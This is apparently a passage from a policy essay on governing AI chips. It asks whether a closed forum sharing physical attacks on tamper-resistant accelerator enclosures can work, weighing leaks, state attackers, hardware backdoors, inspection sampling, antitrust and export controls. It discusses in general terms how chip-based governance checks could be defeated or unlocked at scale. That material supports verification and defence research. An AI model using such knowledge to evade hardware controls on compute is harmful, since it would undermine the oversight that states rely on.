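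The programme had at least a dozen Chinese members in 2025. If it had 12 throughout the 13 years from 2012, three suspected leakers would mean a rate of about 2% per member per year. This estimate is crude because it treats suspicions as facts, starts counting in a year with a leak and covers only the members that worried Microsoft most. But it suggests 0.5% is optimistic for companies under pressure from a capable government. At 2%, a dozen members would between them have a 91% chance of at least one leak in ten years.

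Microsoft kept the programme going but stopped sending code that demonstrates a flaw to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those members now get a more general written description, and only when the patch is released. China has required vulnerability reports within 48 hours since 2021. A chip forum could adopt the same test, and because the test depends on a member's legal duties, the host would not have to judge anyone's loyalty. The forum could not always copy the timing, because a flaw in a circuit may never have a patch.

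So the third premise fails if it means that nothing will ever leak. It can hold for a small group that keeps the most useful details in case files for a few years. Members should assume that a hostile state will eventually read the rest.

### What a state may already know

Some governments already have the skills to find these attacks themselves. In 2016 Lomne described a laboratory at ANSSI that built equipment for physical attacks and followed the technical side of French certifications. Guerin's slide of contributors to the methodology group links to the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence and security service, presumably because the Dutch authority for communications security is part of it. There is no sign that either agency misused what it learned. But an intelligence service that finds an attack on a rival's chips has an obvious reason not to share it with the forum.

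If the attacker already knows a method, members lose nothing to that attacker by sharing it, and they gain a chance to defend against it. A failure of the fourth premise therefore strengthens the case for sharing over secrecy. It also undermines the score, because points for the difficulty of discovering an attack mean little against someone who has already discovered it. Governed chips should therefore also have to meet a separate minimum for the effort of repeating an attack on each additional chip.

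Ansari considers supply-chain attacks a more serious threat from states than probing, because a backdoor added during design or manufacturing would affect a whole production run. A catalogue of laser and probing attacks would not help much against such backdoors, but testing a sample of finished devices might. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one device in 1,000, which would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

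The same arithmetic helps after the chips are sold, provided that states allow inspections. If a state altered 5,000 accelerators and inspectors examined one in every 1,000 chips at random, they would have a more than 99% chance of picking at least one altered chip. They would still have to recognise the alteration. A forum could record the marks each attack leaves on a chip or its enclosure. These records would be very useful to inspectors and would give a state little help in carrying out the attack, although it might learn which marks to hide.

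### €200,000 and a cluster

ENISA's boundary for bespoke equipment is €200,000, or $230,000 at $1.15 to the euro. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a price of $30,000 for an NVIDIA H100, so a machine at the boundary costs less than eight of these chips. That is less than 0.1% of the $300 million that the chips for a cluster of 10,000 would cost, and less than 0.01% of the $3 billion for a cluster of 100,000.

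A chip that gets its High rating largely because attacking it takes expensive machines and experts may not deter a state that can afford plenty of both, though ENISA never meant the boundary to measure deterrence. Twenty machines at €5 million each would cost $115 million, under 4% of the price of the larger cluster's chips.

The time needed per chip is much harder to overcome with money. If those twenty machines each freed one chip per working day, they would free 5,000 accelerators in a year, worth $150 million, which is more than the machines cost. At a month per chip, they would free only 240, worth $7.2 million. Yet in the smartcard table, an attack that takes a month scores only three to five points more than one that takes just under a day. Ansari calls it economically implausible for even a very capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. That seems right if each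 chip takes a month, but doubtful if each takes a day.

A forum should therefore estimate the money and time needed to free the first chip, the hundredth and the ten-thousandth. These estimates would also address O'Donoghue's concern about attacks that scale.

### A smaller industry with dearer hardware

If only two companies sold accelerators with a tamper-proof enclosure, using theoretical designs would do little to hide whose chip a member had attacked. Makers would have more reason to keep quiet, and the forum would probably have to make reporting a condition of certification. But a government has only a few companies to persuade. Ansari notes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the manufacture of advanced logic chips as of 2023.

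Regular private meetings between a few competitors also worry competition authorities. According to the EU General Court's judgment in *Infineon Technologies AG v Commission* (2020), Infineon, Philips, Samsung and Renesas coordinated prices for smartcard chips from 2003 to 2005 through one-to-one contacts and exchanges of commercially sensitive information. The European Commission fined them a total of about €138 million. Nothing connects the cartel with the attacks group, but the industry was setting up its security working groups in the same years, so some of the same companies were sharing attacks while they coordinated prices.

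Having a lawyer at meetings and a fixed agenda would deal with most of the antitrust risk. Members could discuss how an attack works, but not launch dates, customers or how much a countermeasure will add to a chip's price. The certification body should decide when every chip must resist a new attack, because an agreement between chipmakers to wait until 2029 could look like an agreement not to compete on security.

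Export controls make it harder for a forum to have international members. US rules can treat telling a foreign national about controlled technology as an export, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. A forum as international as JHAS might need a licence to discuss the internal design of restricted accelerators with some members, or have to discuss only theoretical designs when those members attended.

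The largest practical difference is probably that AI chips would take longer to replace. Smartcards are cheap, and issuers replace them every few years anyway. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. New designs are slow too. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. An attack reported to the forum in the first year might still work on most chips in the fifth, and members would have to keep it secret all that time.

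Designers could reduce the problem by putting the governance functions in a part that technicians can replace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also favours separate devices, because they can be built for security without slowing down the accelerator and some could be added to existing machines. At an invented price of $1,000 per device, replacing 4 million of them would cost $4 billion plus labour. That is still a lot, but a government could plausibly order the replacement.

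### The states left outside

A closed forum of allied countries suits export controls well, because the seller's government does not need the buyer's government to trust the chip. Aarne and Petrie say that mechanisms for one country's export controls need not be internationally trustworthy, although openness about what the mechanisms do would help trade.

A closed forum suits a treaty badly. If the United States and China agreed to limit certain training runs and relied on governed chips to check each other, China would have to trust chips whose known weaknesses were in a catalogue that only its rivals could read. Aarne and Petrie warn in general terms that a state that secretly found a way to unlock a very large number of devices might become the only one not bound by the rules, and that even the possibility could make some agreements unacceptable to important states. A closed forum would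 collect the kind of knowledge that makes this fear reasonable.

Members could promise to tell every party about any attack that scales, but the excluded state could not check that they had kept the promise. Admitting that state would also be unsafe, because its experts would learn how to defeat chips in their own country's data centres. If the experts were Chinese, the reporting law might require their employers to pass the details to a ministry within two days.

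A company can let a government inspect a design without sharing ways to attack it, as Microsoft once did with China. From at least 2003, Microsoft let the Chinese government review its source code for hidden backdoors, and it later set up "transparency centers" for these reviews. In 2025, Microsoft told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that it had long since retired the centres and that nobody had visited one in China since 2019.

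### A classified group, a public catalogue or testing by rivals

A government could run the group and classify its work. Fewer people would know each attack, and intelligence services might contribute methods they would not show to a trade group. But engineers without clearances could not use the results in their designs, and most foreign laboratories could not attend. The agencies would also decide alone whether to fix a flaw or exploit it. A classified annex makes more sense than a classified forum. Agencies could use it to tell the host that a chip fails, without explaining how, and a cleared laboratory could confirm the failure.

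The opposite choice is to publish everything. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points to an association that develops open hardware to resist physical attacks, on the view that openness leads to a better evaluation of the worst case. This argument is persuasive for the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that the processor can be small and simple enough to publish its design without revealing trade secrets, and that outsiders could compare the design with scans of randomly selected chips.

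Publishing a working attack on an enclosure that nobody can repair would be much riskier. It would help the smugglers and companies that secrecy does slow down, and it would save a state some time. The forum could publish each attack once the last vulnerable chips had left service, or after a fixed period such as eight years, whichever came first. Independent researchers could then check the old scores, which JHAS has never let them do.

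Joint testing by rivals would address the problem of trust most directly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that developing verification methods together could make both sides more willing to rely on them, but warns that some of the work could advance a rival's capabilities. Attack research carries that risk because learning to open an accelerator's enclosure also teaches something about opening other secure chips. A state that broke the enclosure around its own chips would also be tempted to report that it had withstood the attack.

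One of Aarne and Petrie's suggestions would avoid that temptation by having each bloc build the enclosures for the other bloc's chips. Each bloc would then want the enclosures it builds to be as strong as possible. They think this could work for the enclosures but probably not for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw there might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

Closed forums would suit that arrangement better than they would suit a single shared design. Each bloc could run its own forum, attack its enclosures before handing them over, and keep the results from anyone who would try to break in. The processor inside would need a published design that both sides had reviewed. Each bloc would also have to check that the other's enclosures contained no microphone, transmitter or remote switch, which would mean cutting some of them open.
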